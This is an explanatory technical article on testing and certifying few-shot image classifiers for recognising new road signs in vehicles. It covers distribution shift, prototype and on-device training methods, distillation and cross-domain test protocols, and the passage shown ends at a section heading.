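# Testing and certifying few-shot vision systems under distribution shift in road vehicles

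## What few-shot vision, distribution shift and certification mean

Few-shot learning is machine learning in which a model learns to recognise a new class from a handful of labelled examples, typically one to thirty. In computer vision, the examples are images, and the model is nearly always a neural network pretrained on a large collection of other images. Engineers use few-shot learning for important classes with few available images. Those few images will not represent every condition a road vehicle's camera encounters, such as night, rain or a different lens on another car in the range. Distribution shift is any such difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Someone has to vouch for a few-shot vision component before it goes on the road. People in the field call this certification, but they use the word for at least three different things.

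### Five photographs of a new sign

For example, a car's front camera might read traffic signs with a small neural network on a low-power processor. The road authority introduces a new warning sign, and five photographs of it exist, all taken in daylight with one camera. Cars will encounter the sign at night and in rain, and some will have different cameras.

This is realistic. Spain's first overhaul of its road signs in more than 20 years took effect on 1 July 2025, according to Williamson's *Spain overhauls road signs in major 2025 update*, and old signs are being replaced only gradually, as Euro Weekly News' *Spain’s new road signs are live* (2025) reported. A larger change is coming to the United Nations' *Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, which has 75 parties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendments to the 1968 Convention on Road Signs and Signals* gives 12 November 2026 as the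 date a revision enters into force. The Dutch government published the English text of a companion revision to the related European Agreement in Tractatenblad's *Europese Overeenkomst tot aanvulling van het Verdrag inzake verkeerstekens* (2026). States get 15 years to replace signs that do not conform, and old and new signs may stand side by side in the meantime, so a camera has to read both.

The same text requires each state to use an equilateral triangle for danger warnings. The shape helps a camera detect a warning sign but not identify which one it is. Identification depends on the pictogram inside, which is a few pixels across on a distant sign.

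We have only five photographs partly because most signs are rare. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, merged public sign collections and internet sources into a dataset called TS-1M. It has 454 categories, 124 of them warnings, and about 1.27 million images, some of which are artificially altered copies. In the paper, a category is rare if it has fewer than 50 test images. Every category is split between training and testing in the same ratio, so a rare one has fewer than about 220 training images. A "rare" sign in the largest public collection can therefore still have some forty times as many images as our five.

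Labelling is also expensive and labour-intensive, according to Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) in a survey of few-shot learning across image domains, though they give no cost figure. In *Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) describe the usual process at a car supplier, in which a fleet of vehicles records data and human experts then label a large part of it. The fleet has almost nothing to record for a brand-new sign, because the rule takes effect on a fixed date, when few of the signs are up.

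The processor also limits a network's memory, power use and running time. Shoeb and colleagues compare three networks for street scenes, with 31.6, 102.0 and 203.7 million parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, the smallest needs about 126 megabytes for its weights alone and the largest about 815. A chip in a camera housing behind the windscreen can shed little heat, so it has to run on little power. It also has to produce results quickly, because a car at 100 km/h travels almost three metres in a tenth of a second.

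These limits may rule out models that cope well with scarce data. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, CLIP, a network trained on images paired with captions, did well on rare signs and on regions absent from its sign training. Yet they rate vision-language models such as CLIP as the least suitable for deployment. They rate small convolutional networks as the most suitable, but warn that reduced capacity can make them more sensitive to blur. Both ratings are based on architecture and earlier literature rather than measurements, so they still need to be tested.

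### How a few-shot test works

The camera's network consists of a backbone, which turns an image into a vector of numbers called its features, and a classifier, which turns that vector into the name of a sign. Pretraining is the long first stage in which the backbone learns useful features from a large archive. When the new sign arrives, the backbone can stay as it is. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) introduced a simple way to add the class. The method averages the feature vectors of the sign's support images into a prototype and gives each later image the class of the nearest prototype.

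The five photographs, together with labelled images of any other signs in the task, form the support set. The query set holds different images of the same signs, and the tester counts how many of them the adapted model classifies correctly. A task's way is its number of classes, and its shot is the number of support images per class, so our sign plus four existing warning signs, with five photographs each, make a 5-way 5-shot task. The survey *Few-Shot Learning in Video and 3D Object Detection* (2025) calls the general case N-way K-shot, while *Episode-specific Fine-tuning for Metric-based Few-shot Learners with Optimization-based Training* (2025) swaps the letters and calls it K-way-N-shot.

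Each such task, with its own support and query images, is called an episode. A single episode is weak evidence of performance, so researchers draw many at random from an archive and average the scores. For instance, *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning by Representation Fusion* (Adler, Brandstetter and colleagues, 2020) uses 800 episodes of five classes with five test images per class, or 20,000 classifications in total. It reports the mean accuracy with a 95% confidence interval.

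If all five photographs of the new sign go into the support set, the query set contains none. If two are held back, the model learns from only three, and its score on the new sign rests on two images. An alternative is to test the method on other signs that have hundreds of pictures, giving the model only five of each to learn from. This is sensible, but it measures how well the method learns similar signs, not how well this particular model has learned the new one.

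Many methods also train on episodes, a stage called meta-training. The model adapts to a support set, its errors on the query set produce a loss, and the model is updated using that loss so that it adapts better next time. In the final test, the query labels are used only for scoring, and the classes must be new. Wang and colleagues write this condition as $C_b \cap C_n = \emptyset$, where $C_b$ are the base classes, which have many labels, and $C_n$ are the novel ones. Way and shot are usually the same in training and testing.

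That setup fits the camera badly, because the car has to pick out one new sign among all the old ones rather than choose among five new signs. If it already knew the 124 warning categories of TS-1M, our new sign would make the task 125-way, and blind guessing would be right 0.8% of the time instead of 20%. *Variational Prototyping-Encoder* (2019) reports a traffic-sign test closer to this, in which the candidates included signs from training as well as new ones. The paper describes the usual test, which leaves out the training classes, as far easier.

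*Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (2026) argues that pretraining the backbone on abundant labelled images of the same kind as the test images makes the task easier and biases reported scores upward. This is less of a problem for a vehicle maker, which has its own archive of sign images and may as well use it. But the resulting score depends on both the archive and the method, so another firm with a smaller archive can't assume it would get the same result.

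### What can shift

Write $x$ for an image from the camera and $y$ for the correct label. The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ gives the probability of meeting that image with that label. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in this distribution. It helps to split the distribution up, which one can do in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

In covariate shift, the distribution of images $p(x)$ changes while $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each class given an image, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons of them. Similarly, a road sign belongs to the same class when it is wet and seen at night, but a network can still misclassify it because it has learned only an approximation of $p(y\mid x)$. The approximation is good for images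 like those in the training set, and night images can be unlike any of them.

In **prior shift**, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change but the appearance of each class does not. Suppose a blurred triangle fits the new sign and the old deer warning equally well. "Deer" is the right guess ten times in eleven where deer signs are ten times as common as the new one, but only half the time where the two are equally common. Testing on episodes with the same number of query images per class, like those Adler and colleagues drew, implicitly assumes that the classes are equally common.

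**A changed relation between image and label.** In concept shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes, so the same image can require a different label. A red-ringed "50" means 50 kilometres per hour in France and 50 miles per hour in Britain. If the label is the legal limit rather than the printed number, the system can't determine it from the sign alone and also needs to know which country it is in.

**Classes never seen in training** include our warning sign until someone updates the camera. Adler and colleagues treat a new class as a small prior shift, since its $p(y)$ only rises from zero. Shoeb and colleagues instead class it as semantic shift, give electric scooters as an example, and point out that developers cannot fully anticipate such classes. For a vehicle, the second view seems better. Prior shift assumes that $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same, but the training data had no $p(x\mid y)$ for a class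 that never occurred. The effect is also not small, because a classifier without the class gets it wrong every time unless it can decline to answer.

An accuracy score counts all mistakes alike, though some are more dangerous than others. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sign that orders drivers to stop and is unlike anything the network was trained on. If the network fails to recognise the sign, the car may not stop, but if it mistakes the sign for a different one that also means stop, no hazard follows. The paper concerns networks that detect objects or label pixels, not plain classifiers, but the same reasoning applies.

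In the running example, the class is new and the images also change, from daylight photographs to a wet night. This second shift is between the support and query images. In cross-domain few-shot learning, the gap is normally between the pretraining images and the new task. For example, a backbone learns from everyday photographs and then has to sort X-rays using a few labelled X-rays, so the support and query images still come from the same source. Wang and colleagues mention one method built for a gap between the support and query sets, but they note that it needs the same classes in both domains, which a new sign rules out.

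Vehicle engineers specify the conditions a system must handle in an operational design domain, or ODD. The standard SAE J3016, which Abrecht and colleagues quote, defines it as the operating conditions for which designers built a driving system, including limits of environment, geography, time of day and road type. An ODD might begin with "rural roads, day and night, up to moderate rain". Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the ODD, which describes the world, from $p(x,y)$, which describes what reaches the network. If engineers swap the camera for another model and drive the same road in the same rain, the ODD stays the same but the pixels change. They add that nobody can specify an ODD down to the pixels, because the combinations are practically infinite. A tester can use an ODD to decide which photographs to collect, but not to show that the collection is complete.

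### Three things "certify" can mean

In the strictest sense, certification means a mathematical proof about a model's outputs. A typical proof shows that for one given image $x_0$, the network returns the same class for every image $x$ with $\lVert x - x_0\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$, meaning that no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The proof holds without exception within that range, but rain on a lens changes many pixel values by large amounts, which can put the image outside it. The proof also shows only that the class is stable, not that it is correct. Abrecht and colleagues hold that most properties of deep networks cannot be formally analysed at all, which leaves mostly statistical black-box tests.

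Certification can also mean using those tests to put an upper bound on the failure rate, with a stated confidence. If a model reads 300 images without an error, one can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 1% of such images. This holds only if the 300 images are independent draws from the distribution the car will meet. 300 consecutive video frames of one plate on one afternoon are neither independent nor representative of that distribution.

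The last meaning of certification is legal. An authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale (type approval) or, as in the United States, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the rules. Either process covers the vehicle as a whole, not the classifier separately. A safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, usually links a component's test scores to the behaviour of the whole car.

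People easily confuse these meanings. Shoeb and colleagues observe that limits in "certification and safety guarantees" may constrain updates to a model already in use, but they do not say which kind of certification they mean. Their remedy is to freeze every existing parameter and train only a small added part for the new class. This is attractive for our sign because the old parameters keep their values, but the classifier as a whole still changes. It now has one more possible answer for every triangle the camera sees, so it may mistake a deer sign that it read correctly last week for the new sign. Whether the earlier evidence still applies depends on what kind of evidence it was.

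A few-shot test protocol measures average accuracy over episodes, nearly always using stand-in classes from an archived dataset. The question is which kind of certification this average can support: a proof, a bound on failures, or an approval.

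## Choosing a few-shot learner that fits the processor

Before testing the camera, an engineer has to choose how it will learn the new sign. The options are to add a prototype and leave the backbone unchanged, retrain only the final layer, update a few selected layers, or tune the whole network. Each option takes more computation than the one before it and changes more of a network that already reads the old signs.

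### Prototypes on a frozen backbone

The prototype method of Snell and colleagues is the cheapest. With $f(x)$ for the feature vector of image $x$ and $N_k$ for the number of support images in class $k$, the prototype is:

$$c_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} f(x_i)$$

A function called the softmax then turns distances into probabilities that add up to one, with the nearest prototype getting the largest share. If $d_k$ is the distance from the image's feature vector to prototype $k$, the probability of class $k$ is:

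$$p_k=\frac{e^{-d_k}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}$$

Snell and colleagues used the squared Euclidean distance, while some later systems use cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the vectors.

Suppose the backbone produced two features instead of several hundred. Five photographs of the old deer sign land at (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the deer prototype is (0, 0). Five photographs of the new sign land at (3, 0), (5, 0), (4, −1), (4, 1) and (4, 0), so its prototype is (4, 0). The class boundary is the vertical line halfway between the prototypes, where the first feature equals 2. A dirty deer sign at (1.8, 0) has a squared distance of 3.24 from the deer prototype and 4.84 from the new one, so the model classifies it as a deer sign with a probability of 83%.

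If the photograph at (5, 0) is replaced with a blurred one that the backbone places at (0, 0), the new sign's prototype moves to (3, 0) and the boundary to 1.5. The dirty deer sign hasn't moved, but its squared distance from the shifted prototype is 1.44, and the model now classifies it as the new sign with a probability of 86%. One bad photograph out of five is enough to make the camera misread an old sign. If the blur had pushed the point sideways, to (5, 5), the boundary would have tilted by about 14 degrees. In general, moving one of $N$ support points a distance $\delta$ towards the other prototype moves the boundary by $\delta/(2N)$, which is half a unit here and would be less than a tenth of a unit with 29 photographs.

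This classifier needs no special hardware, as one can see by expanding the squared distance:

$$-\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert^2 = 2c_k\cdot f(x)-\lVert c_k\rVert^2-\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The other terms form an ordinary linear layer with weights $2c_k$ and bias $-\lVert c_k\rVert^2$. In the original example, the new sign has weights (8, 0) and bias −16, and the deer sign has zero weights and zero bias, so the layer picks the new sign when the first feature exceeds 2, as before.

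den Blanken, Lefebvre and Frenkel (2026), in *Versatile On-device Adaptation at the Edge*, use this rewriting on a research chip. To add a class, the chip appends one row of weights and one bias and leaves the existing ones as they were. The circuitry for learning takes up only 0.5% of the chip's area, because learning reuses the hardware that runs the network anyway. The same design also learns from text descriptions and from examples placed in its input sequence, which earlier chips handled with separate hardware if at all.

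The evidence on images is thin, though. Den Blanken and colleagues tested images only with handwritten characters of 28 by 28 pixels, which the chip reads as a single stream. With one example per character, its accuracy was 96.8% among five characters and 83.3% among 32. Their test on spoken keywords is closer to our case because it added new classes to old ones. The chip learned 100 new words from five recordings each, on top of 100 it had already learned, and its accuracy over all 200 was 71.8%. They name the small datasets and networks as a limitation.

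Wibowo, Cioflan and colleagues (2024), in *12 mJ per Class On-Device Online Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, tested on photographs, using a microcontroller that draws about 50 milliwatts. In their system, O-FSCIL, a backbone produces 1,280 features, a small extra layer reduces them to 256, and an expandable memory holds one prototype per class. To learn a class, the chip runs five labelled images through the network once and stores the average of their features, leaving everything else unchanged. Reducing each number in a prototype to 3 bits did not lower accuracy, so a class occupies 96 bytes and a hundred classes 9.6 kilobytes.

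If the backbone will stay frozen, its pretraining has to produce features that can also separate classes added later. A network trained to separate 60 classes tends to use only the directions in feature space that distinguish those 60, so a 61st class has no direction of its own. Wibowo and colleagues add a pretraining penalty that pushes features towards right angles to each other, so the network uses more directions. With a large backbone, ResNet-12, this raised average accuracy from 64.8% to 67.9%.

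O-FSCIL uses roughly 12 millijoules and a quarter of a second to learn a class. The small model that does this on the chip averaged 62.4% accuracy, while the paper's headline figure of 68.62% comes from a ResNet-12 run on a graphics card. The benchmark, CIFAR-100, consists of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The model starts with 60 base classes and then learns 40 more from five images each, in eight sessions. Its accuracy fell from 77.0% at the start to 51.4% over all 100 classes at the end.

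That last figure combines old and new classes. If accuracy on the 60 base classes had stayed at 77.0%, accuracy on the 40 new ones would have been only 13%. The model must have mistaken some base-class images for new classes, so its accuracy on the new classes was higher than 13%. That accuracy matters most to someone adding one sign to a working camera, but Wibowo and colleagues don't report it separately.

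### Retraining the last layer

An engineer can train the final layer by gradient descent instead of averaging features. The network classifies the support images, a loss measures its errors, and an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the layer's weights to reduce the loss.

Retraining the layer that produces the features can use much more energy while barely improving accuracy. Wibowo and colleagues tried this as an optional step, with a layer that produces 256 features. On their largest microcontroller model, it raised the energy per class from 23 to 322 millijoules and the average accuracy on the chip from 66.51% to 66.56%.

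The backbone's features limit what the final layer can distinguish. If two pictograms get almost the same feature vector, no final layer can separate them, however long it trains. A backbone trained on everyday photographs may not have learned to represent the small strokes that distinguish one warning sign from another. When images differ a lot from those in pretraining, an earlier part of the network has to change.

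### Updating selected layers

Changing the backbone takes memory. Training has a forward pass, which computes the output and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes how the loss changes with each parameter (the parameter's gradient). In a layer $y=Wx+b$, the gradient for the weights $W$ depends on the layer's input $x$, so the chip has to keep $x$ from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches that layer. The gradient for the biases $b$ doesn't involve $x$, so updating biases takes less memory than updating weights, especially in early layers, where the inputs are large.

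Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory*, built a training method around this difference. PyTorch, an ordinary framework, needed 303 megabytes to train one small network even with a single image at a time, while their method reached the same accuracy with 141 kilobytes. They measured, layer by layer, how much accuracy each possible update would add, then searched for the best combination within a memory limit. A 43-layer network has about $10^{30}$ combinations, so they used an evolutionary search, which tries variations on the best candidates so far. Under a limit of 100 kilobytes, the chosen scheme froze the first 20 layers and updated the biases of the last 22 layers, along with some or all of the weights in six layers.

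Two more changes made this work on a real chip. First, the software prepares the backward pass in advance, leaves out everything that belongs to frozen weights, and applies each gradient immediately so that the chip can discard it. Second, Lin and colleagues added a scaling factor, because storing the weights as 8-bit integers distorts the size of the gradients relative to the weights. The scaling factor raised the average accuracy of 8-bit training over eight datasets from 64.9% to 73.5%, about the same as training at full precision.

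The complete method used 206 of a microcontroller's 320 kilobytes of working memory and was 89.1% accurate at telling whether a picture contains a person, compared with 88.7% for the same network trained in the cloud. The survey *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) still ranks this sparse update as the most accurate of the four methods it compares.

Lin and colleagues trained on whole datasets rather than a few examples, mostly for 50 passes through the data. According to *TinyTrain* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2024), this could take up to ten days on such a chip. The selection of layers also stays fixed after deployment, whatever the new task is.

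### How TinyTrain chooses what to tune

TinyTrain makes the selection on the device, separately for each task. Beforehand, on a server, Kwon and colleagues pretrain a small network on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then meta-train it for 200,000 episodes with the prototype loss above, using cosine distance. Meta-training takes five to six hours and is done once per network design.

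On the device, the procedure starts with a backward pass over the new support images. A convolutional layer's output consists of many channels, each a small map of where some pattern occurs in the image. For each channel $o$, the device computes a quantity called Fisher information:

$$\Delta_o=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{d=1}^{D}a_{nd}\,g_{nd}\Big)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $a_{nd}$ is the channel's activation at position $d$ for image $n$, and $g_{nd}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. Apart from its sign, the inner sum approximates how much switching the channel off would change the loss. A high value therefore means that the new task depends on the channel.

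Adding up the channels of layer $i$ gives its importance $P_i$. The device then divides by what the layer would cost to train:

$$s_i=\frac{P_i}{\dfrac{\lVert W_i\rVert}{\max_l \lVert W_l\rVert}\times\dfrac{M_i}{\max_l M_l}}$$

Here $\lVert W_i\rVert$ is the number of parameters in the layer and $M_i$ its number of multiply-add operations, each as a fraction of the largest value in any layer. A layer with importance 6 and half the maximum on both counts scores 24, so it ranks ahead of a layer with importance 10 and the maximum on both counts, which scores 10.

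The device selects layers in order of score until the next one would exceed a memory budget of about 1 megabyte or a limit on computation, for example 15% of the network's operations. Within each selected layer, it tunes only the channels with the highest Fisher information. Since it has no spare labelled images to use as queries, it makes altered copies of the support images, classifies them against the prototypes of the originals, and uses the errors as the loss.

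Dividing Fisher information by resource use makes little difference to accuracy. On one network, MCUNet, ranking by Fisher information alone averaged 69.2%, compared with 69.3% for the full score. Meta-training raises accuracy more, by 5.6 percentage points on average.

For a cross-domain evaluation, with classes unlike the pretraining images, Kwon and colleagues drew 200 tasks from each of nine datasets, including German traffic signs, aircraft, birds and handwritten characters. MCUNet has 0.46 million parameters, about a seventieth of the smallest street-scene network that Shoeb and colleagues compared, and gave these results:

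| What the device tunes | Accuracy, traffic signs | Mean accuracy, nine datasets | Backward-pass memory | Backward-pass operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prototypes only) | 35.5% | 44.5% | none | none |
| Last layer | 55.3% | 54.6% | 2.03 MB | 1.57 million |
| Fixed selection, as in Lin and colleagues | 72.8% | 64.3% | 1.43 MB | 11.9 million |
| Small added modules (TinyTL) | 78.9% | 66.1% | 542 MB | 26.4 million |
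| TinyTrain's selection | 79.3% | 69.3% | 0.89 MB | 6.51 million |
| Whole network | 82.0% | 66.9% | 906 MB | 44.9 million |

Retraining the last layer takes few operations but more memory than TinyTrain, because MCUNet's last layer has many weights and the optimiser stores three further numbers for each. The TinyTL row is relevant to Shoeb and colleagues' remedy of training only a small addition. Freezing the old parameters doesn't by itself ensure that training uses few resources, because the backward pass still has to run through the whole network if the additions are spread throughout it.

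Most of the thousandfold saving from 906 to 0.89 megabytes comes from batch size, since the first figure is for batches of 100 images and the second for one image at a time. Tuning the whole network on single images would take roughly 16 megabytes, as estimated from MCUNet's parameter count. The comparison is still reasonable, because Kwon and colleagues used the large batches after accuracy collapsed with smaller ones. The 0.89 megabytes also leaves out the frozen weights, which a microcontroller keeps in separate storage. With all weights in working memory, the peak is 2.71 megabytes. A camera processor that can hold a 126-megabyte street-scene network has ample room for that, so TinyTrain's advantage is greatest on chips smaller than those a car's camera may have.

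The abstract reports that TinyTrain beats tuning the whole network by 3.6 to 5.0% in relative terms, which is a difference of 2.4 to 3.3 percentage points between the averages in the results. On traffic signs, tuning the whole network is ahead by 2.7 points with MCUNet, while TinyTrain is ahead by 1.9 and 0.6 points with the other two networks. Kwon and colleagues suspect that tuning every parameter on so few images leads to overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training images.

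The traffic-sign tasks average 22.5 classes with 29 support images per class, nearly six times our five photographs. Only the handwritten-character tasks come close, with an average of 4.6 images per class. TinyTrain scored 73.8% on those and whole-network tuning 72.7%, but we can infer little about performance on a road at night from results on ink against a plain background.

Training time also depends on the number of images. On a Raspberry Pi Zero 2, a cheap computer with 512 megabytes of memory, TinyTrain took about nine minutes with MCUNet, while tuning the whole network took two hours. Kwon and colleagues give 25 training images as the example for these timings, but the traffic-sign tasks used for the 79.3% result had 446 support images on average. If the time grows in proportion, TinyTrain would take about two and a half hours on such a task.

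Plain prototypes may still be viable despite the 35.5% figure, because the backbone in that test had learned from everyday photographs and had never trained on road signs. The other datasets suggest that this matters a great deal. TinyTrain improved on plain prototypes by 13 to 22 points for flowers, birds, fungi, textures and everyday objects, and by 26 to 44 points for signs, aircraft, characters and drawings. A vehicle maker can train its backbone on its own archive of signs, which should close much of the gap before the new sign arrives. None of these experiments tried this, so we don't know how much of the gap it would close for a network this small.

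Other recent work extends training to more kinds of chips and networks. *Tin-Tin* (2025) trains using only integers, for microcontrollers without floating-point hardware, though its reported accuracy is for handwritten digits. *TrainDeeploy* (2026) fine-tunes small transformers, whereas Kwon and colleagues tested convolutional networks.

### Small backbones from large ones

If the backbone will stay frozen, it helps to start with a better one. Large pretrained networks produce features that separate many classes they never trained on, but they don't fit on the chip. Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the features of a large one, the teacher. The student's loss is the difference between its feature vector for an image and the teacher's, so the images need no labels.

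*TinySSL* (2026) trains a small model for microcontrollers to match a larger one. The teacher is a transformer with 22 million parameters, trained without labels. The student, the only part that goes onto the device, is a convolutional backbone with fewer than 500,000 parameters. It is trained to match the teacher's features at several depths as well as the final output, because locating an object requires position information that is lost in the final averaging step.

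*Continual Error Correction on Low-Resource Devices* (2025) combines distillation and prototypes in one system. A server tunes DINOv2, a large pretrained network, with the prototype loss so that distances between its features become useful for classification. The server then distils the tuned network into a small one and computes the prototypes, and the device corrects errors later. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning for Edge AI via Knowledge Distillation on MobileViT* (2026) also combines distillation with few-shot learning, using a compact transformer as the student.

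Distillation suits a vehicle maker because it can use the many road images a fleet records without the expense of labelling them. It can also help with our new sign, even if none of the night and rain images shows it, because the student can learn from them to give a wet triangle nearly the same features as a dry one. However, the student can match these features only as well as the teacher does, and with a fortieth of the parameters it has to lose some of the teacher's ability. The student needs its own tests, because the teacher's scores don't carry over.

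### Learning at the manufacturer or in the vehicle

The camera's maker could teach it the new sign at headquarters and send every car the result, or let each car learn for itself.

The manufacturer has the five photographs, people to check their labels, and the archive of old signs. A car on the road will soon pass more examples of the new sign than the manufacturer has, some of them at night or in rain, but those images come without labels. Drivers can't label signs while driving, and if the network labels its own images, it may train on its own mistakes. In the prototype example, one misplaced image out of five made the camera misread a deer sign.

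Computation is hardly a constraint for the manufacturer. A server has room for the 906 megabytes that whole-network tuning took in the tests, and can repeat the training with different settings and keep the best result. In the car, whether computation is a constraint depends on the method. *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator* (2026) describes conventional edge devices as still insufficient for efficient training. Prototypes avoid this problem because they need only forward passes, so any processor that can recognize signs can also learn a new one. Energy barely matters in a car, although much of this research tries to save it. TinyTrain used at most 1.31 kilojoules on the Raspberry Pi, which would run a 10-watt lamp for about two minutes. O-FSCIL needs about a hundred-thousandth of that to learn a class, though on different hardware and with smaller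 images.

Traceability means being able to establish, after a misreading, which model was running and what it had learned from. If the manufacturer does the learning, the whole fleet gets one tested version, which an investigator can rerun. This requires a secure way to deliver updates, and *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) lists the security of over-the-air updates among the gaps in research on small devices. If the cars learn separately, a fleet of a million cars can end up with a million different classifiers. An investigator would need a car's support images, their labels and its software version to reconstruct its classifier. Whether the law lets a car change its own classifier is a separate question.

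The choice of learner affects traceability as much as the place of learning does. With a frozen backbone and unchanged old prototypes, the scores of all old classes stay the same, so an old sign whose reading changes can only change to the new sign. The manufacturer can run its archive through the updated model and count the images of old signs that are now read as the new sign. Tuning the backbone removes this guarantee because it changes the features of every image. The old prototypes no longer fit, and the system has to recompute them from stored images of the old signs. Five images for each of 124 warning signs, at the 128 by 128 pixels that MCUNet takes, occupy about 30 megabytes uncompressed. After tuning, any sign could be mistaken for any other, so the manufacturer has to repeat the whole test.

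For a single new sign, the manufacturer could combine the two approaches by computing the prototype itself, checking it against the archive and sending every car the same few hundred bytes. This works only if all the cars run the same backbone. The prototype would also have to work with every camera in the range, even though all five photographs came from a single camera.

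## Building a test that contains the shift

A test can show whether the new sign's prototype works at night, in rain and behind other lenses only if the test images include those conditions. Researchers use three protocols to test few-shot models under shift. Each produces an accuracy figure, so readers can easily mistake a score from one protocol for the answer to a question that only another tests.

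| Protocol | Labelled images | Test images | What the score tells us about the new sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain few-shot learning | New classes from a new domain | Same classes, same new domain | How well a camera would learn it from photographs taken in the conditions of use |
| Low-shot robustness | Familiar conditions | Same classes, unseen conditions | Whether a finished model that includes it still works at night |
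| Support-query shift | New classes in one condition | Same classes in another condition | Whether daylight photographs are enough to learn it for a wet night |

These scores can differ widely, as the earlier example with two features shows. The deer prototype was at (0, 0), the new sign's prototype was at (4, 0), and the boundary was where the first feature equals 2. Suppose darkness lowers the first feature of every image by 2.5, and the test photographs would otherwise have the same features as the support photographs. The five deer signs move away from the boundary, so the camera still classifies them correctly. Four of the five new signs drop below 2, so the camera classifies them as deer signs. Its accuracy is 60% overall and 20% on the new sign. If the support photographs had also been taken at night, both prototypes would have moved too, and the boundary would be at −0.5. With the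 same backbone and the same darkness, a cross-domain test would therefore give 100% and a support-query test 60%.

### Labelled images from the new domain

A cross-domain score measures adaptation, or how well a model trained on one kind of image learns another kind from a few examples. The TinyTrain experiments measured this, with traffic signs among the new domains.

A common benchmark is the Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning, or BSCD-FSL, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2020. The training images always come from miniImageNet, which has 60,000 everyday photographs in 100 classes (*SVasP*, 2024). The test tasks come from four other collections, which the survey *Deep Learning for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Visual Recognition* (2023) ranks by their distance from miniImageNet: diseased leaves, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays.

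*Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026), which still uses this benchmark, explains the tiers by how their images differ from those in miniImageNet. The leaf photographs are natural images of a specialised subject. The satellite images show natural scenes in colour but lack perspective. The X-rays lack perspective, natural scenery and two of the three colour channels.

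By these criteria, an image of a road sign on a wet night is closer to everyday photographs than any of the four collections, since it keeps the perspective, surroundings and much of the colour. The sign can still be hard to read, because the tiers rank whole collections by general appearance, and identifying a warning sign can depend on a few blurred pixels. A score on chest X-rays, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform on signs.

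According to *Self-training for Few-shot Transfer Across Extreme Task Differences* (2020), the leading few-shot methods failed on BSCD-FSL. The best existing method was plain transfer, which trains an ordinary classifier on the base images and fits a new linear layer for each task. The paper averaged accuracy over 600 tasks of five classes each, with one or five labelled images per class.

*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) is a larger benchmark built from ten existing collections, including German traffic signs. Eight of them contribute about 70% of their classes to training and 15% each to validation and testing. The traffic signs and one set of everyday objects appear only in testing. Each task has between five and 50 classes, or up to as many as the collection has if that is fewer than 50. The support set has up to 500 images and is unbalanced, because classes that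 are common in the collection tend to get more. The query set has the same number of images for every class, at most ten.

A method's average rank over the ten collections is a poor guide to its score on traffic signs. Among methods trained on ImageNet alone, the one with the best average rank, which starts from prototypes and then tunes by gradient descent, scored 48.8% on signs. Plain prototypes scored 47.1%. A simple baseline that trains a new output layer, and optionally the backbone, scored 66.8%, although its average rank was slightly worse than that of plain prototypes. Someone choosing a learner for our camera by average rank would have picked one that scored 18 percentage points below this baseline on signs. However, these tasks could include many more than five images per class, and Triantafillou and colleagues found that prototypes do comparatively well with very few images and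 gain less from additional ones.

The score also depends on which other images a method may use in training. Wang and colleagues divide methods that train on a single source into those that may also use images from the target domain during training and those that may not. Yao (2021), in *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Unlabelled Data*, tested both kinds on clip art, paintings and sketches. A backbone trained only on photographs averaged 59.3%, while Yao's method, which also used unlabelled images from the target domain, averaged 71.1%. Some of the gain may come from other differences in training. The unlabelled images showed 261 classes, none of them among the 20 test classes. A vehicle maker is in a similar position, with night footage of old signs but none of the new one. It can reasonably use that footage, as long as it doesn't compare the resulting score with those of methods that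 had no such images.

For our sign, a cross-domain score answers a hypothetical question, because we have no labelled photographs from a wet night.

### The same signs in unseen conditions

To test low-shot robustness, an engineer tunes a pretrained model on a few labelled images from familiar conditions, then scores it on the same classes in conditions those images did not include. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, ran this test with several datasets, architectures and kinds of pretraining, and found that no model was usually more robust than the others.

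The drop in accuracy measures the effect of the shift only if the familiar and shifted test sets are otherwise comparable. If a camera's daylight set contains mostly speed limits and its night set mostly warning signs, the night score could be lower simply because warning signs are harder to tell apart. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested models trained on full datasets. They matched the classes in the familiar and shifted sets, and chose shifted sets whose labels people had carefully reviewed.

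This protocol suits the finished classifier, which covers the 124 old warnings and the new sign. The new sign needs its own score in every condition, because overall accuracy can hide a complete failure on it. With equal numbers of test images for all 125 classes, a camera that never recognised the new sign at night would lose only 0.8 percentage points.

### Support and query images from different conditions

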